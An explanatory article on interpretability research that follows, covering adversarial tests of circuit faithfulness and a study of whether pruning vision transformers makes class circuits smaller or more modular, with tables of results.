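| Deletion only | 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | below 0.05% |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

Random restoration didn't expose the problem with the small circuit, but the adversary did. The circuit's six pieces closely match the most influential pieces in the larger circuit, where some carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to the verb "lost". They also work for "The lady lost her crown". But they leave out the parts of the model that favour other words, and the parts that counteract those. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same fault in most methods that find circuits by masking alone, and they regard a circuit that does better than the full model as a warning sign.

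An adversary can also be too powerful. With enough freedom, it can combine small, irrelevant effects until they change the output, which makes a good explanation fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know exactly how powerful the adversary should be, but they suggest requiring a circuit to withstand the ablations that people are likely to perform in practice. Their own method of splitting the model withstood a weak adversary fairly well but a strong one very badly. The KL divergence from the full model's predictions rose from 0.83 to 40.2 when the adversary had 320 optimisation steps instead of 20.

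*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces each ablated part with the constant that keeps the loss lowest, which gives smaller circuits with a lower loss. A constant carries no information about the input, so this is a reasonable way to measure how much a part's changing activation contributes. But the constants are also chosen to make the circuit perform as well as possible, so good performance is weaker evidence that the full network works the same way.

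### A fairer comparison of dense and pruned models

Zhang's study of vision transformers compares a dense image classifier, DeiT-III, with versions pruned to 70% and 90% sparsity. Zhang pruned most of these versions with Wanda, then trained them for two more passes through ImageNet, either on the correct labels or to copy the dense model's outputs (distillation). As a control, Zhang finetuned the dense model on the labels without pruning it.

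For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for a small circuit that could predict whether the model would assign an image to that class. The search covered 74,160 nodes and used mean ablation, with three safeguards.

The circuit had to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Zhang showed why this matters with an image version of the nonsense-pronoun experiment. When Zhang searched for circuits in the dense model that would label images of one class as another, unrelated class, the circuits did so with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy was close to chance. The search could therefore produce circuits that follow a false rule, as long as the rule was consistent.

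Zhang also prevented normalisation from amplifying the remaining activations by making each normalisation layer divide by the full model's scale or the circuit's, whichever was larger. Freezing the scale at exactly the full model's value had made the search unstable, and nine circuits were left with no nodes.

The third safeguard was to compare circuits that matched their models equally well. A circuit can look smaller simply because it matches less well, and raw agreement can be high by chance when a model rarely chooses the class. Zhang therefore used Cohen's kappa:

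κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a circuit and its model agree on 90% of images, κ is 0.8 when chance agreement is 50%, but 0.5 when chance agreement is 80%. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the models and trimmed the other models' circuits until they only just reached it. This target averaged 0.69, so the circuits are still far from perfect copies of their models.

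### More modular weights, but no simpler decisions

A network is modular if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Filan and colleagues, according to Zhang, reported in 2020 and 2021 that pruning made fully connected networks more modular than copies with shuffled weights, but didn't do so for small convolutional networks. This gave some reason to hope that pruning separates a network into parts that people could study one at a time.

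Zhang divided each feed-forward block into 12 groups and added up the share of each group's connection weight that led outside the group. The modularity gap is this total for shuffled copies of the network minus the total for the real network, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The gap rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning without pruning left it at 0.27.

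A gap of 0.54 across 12 groups means that the share of weight leaving a group was on average only 4.5 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy. Most of the increase in the gap came from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33.

The circuits for individual classes did not become simpler. In the dense model, they contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000. In the four models pruned with Wanda, they were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. Magnitude pruning to 70% made them 2.12 points larger. Finetuning alone added 0.24 points, so extra training explains only part of the growth. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many of their nodes as before pruning.

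The pruned models' circuits did have fewer weights than the unpruned models' circuits, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning had removed weights throughout the models, and the circuits used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. A person has fewer connections to trace after pruning but just as many nodes to understand, and 11,000 is too many to read with or without pruning.

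The size comparison depends on how the search works. Without the limit on normalisation, the circuits of the distilled models looked slightly smaller than the dense model's, although the differences could be due to chance. Pruned models are also more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages (mean ablation), the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models kept about half, and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none. Mean ablation may therefore make the pruned models' circuits look too large.

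To check this, Zhang replaced ablated nodes with their activations on other images. The distilled model at 70% sparsity still had larger circuits than the dense model, but the one at 90% no longer clearly did. Pruning didn't clearly reduce circuit size under any of the alternative settings. The evidence that pruning didn't simplify these decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more complex.

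The list of nodes in a circuit is less certain than the circuit's size. In two runs that differed only in their random starting values, 65% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Someone who interpreted the circuit from a single run might describe nodes that an equally good circuit doesn't need.

### Putting the weights back

Zhang also tested whether the dense model's circuits contained what each class depended on. Zhang pruned the model to 70% sparsity without retraining it, which damaged some classes badly. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights inside that class's circuit and measured how much of the lost log-probability returned. The restored weights were only about 4% of the weights in the main layers.

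For example, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit. The table combines the results for all 100 classes.

| Weights restored | Damage undone, Wanda | Damage undone, magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| In the class's own circuit | 93% | 81% |
| In other classes' circuits or random groups of nodes | at most 42% | at most 42% |
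| With the best class-specific importance score | 65% | 66% |

Zhang restored the same number of weights in the first two rows. Zhang also restored weights that were outside the circuit but had similar pruning scores, in equal numbers in every layer. Restoring these undid only 8% of the damage from Wanda, compared with 94% for weights inside the circuit. The circuits were therefore parts of the network that mattered much more to one class than to others. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity.

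This test is a stronger check than task loss because the search never used information about pruning damage. But it shows which nodes a decision depends on, not how they work together to make it. Zhang ran the test only on circuits from the dense model, so it doesn't directly check the pruned models' circuits.

### The effects of finetuning

Zhang's finetuned control also shows that it can be misleading to compare a pruned model's neurons, features and attribution maps only with those of the original dense model. The table gives results for models finetuned on labels after pruning with Wanda.

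| Measure (higher is better) | Dense | Finetuned only | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well important neurons identify a class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| How well SAE features identify a class | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Attribution maps' advantage over a random order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neurons in the model at 70% sparsity seem less distinct than those in the original dense model, but they are slightly more distinct than those in the finetuned control. Pruning had the opposite effect on neurons in a second model, DeiT-B, so these results show no general benefit.

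The SAE features became slightly less distinct in both models after pruning. But the SAEs also reproduced the pruned models' activations less accurately, so worse SAEs may partly explain the difference.

The last row shows how much faster a model loses confidence when Zhang removes pixels in the attribution map's order instead of at random. At 90% sparsity, the maps were hardly better than a random order. Pruning seemed to improve the maps on the usual score, which leaves out the random comparison, because the pruned models were fragile.

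Changes on these measures also had no clear relation to changes in circuit size. The strongest correlation across the 100 classes was 0.15. Clearer neurons or better attribution scores are therefore poor evidence that the circuit behind a decision has become simpler.

### Why sparse training could still work

Zhang's results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues because the two studies produced sparsity in different ways. Wanda and magnitude pruning delete weights after a network has learned its computation with no limit on connections, and neither method favours weights that keep different classes separate. Zhang then gave the pruned models only two passes of training at a low learning rate, with the deleted weights fixed at zero, so they had little opportunity to reorganise.

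The amount of sparsity also differs. At 90% sparsity, a feed-forward neuron in Zhang's models still reads from about 77 of its 768 inputs. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, and the connections can still change during training. According to *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of this approach is certainty that the model's parts have few interactions and that no extra weights exist only because concepts overlap.

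Zhang also cites image classifiers that Golechha and colleagues trained to have modular weights. These classifiers had smaller circuits for each class, but their groups of neurons were no more specialised in particular classes. Training can therefore produce smaller circuits where later pruning doesn't, but even then the modules need not do separate parts of the work.

Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold difference still needs stricter testing. It comes from a search that optimised for correct answers, used mean ablation and let normalisation amplify what remained. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformers with sparse weights from the start, which would show more directly whether the difference depends on when a network becomes sparse.
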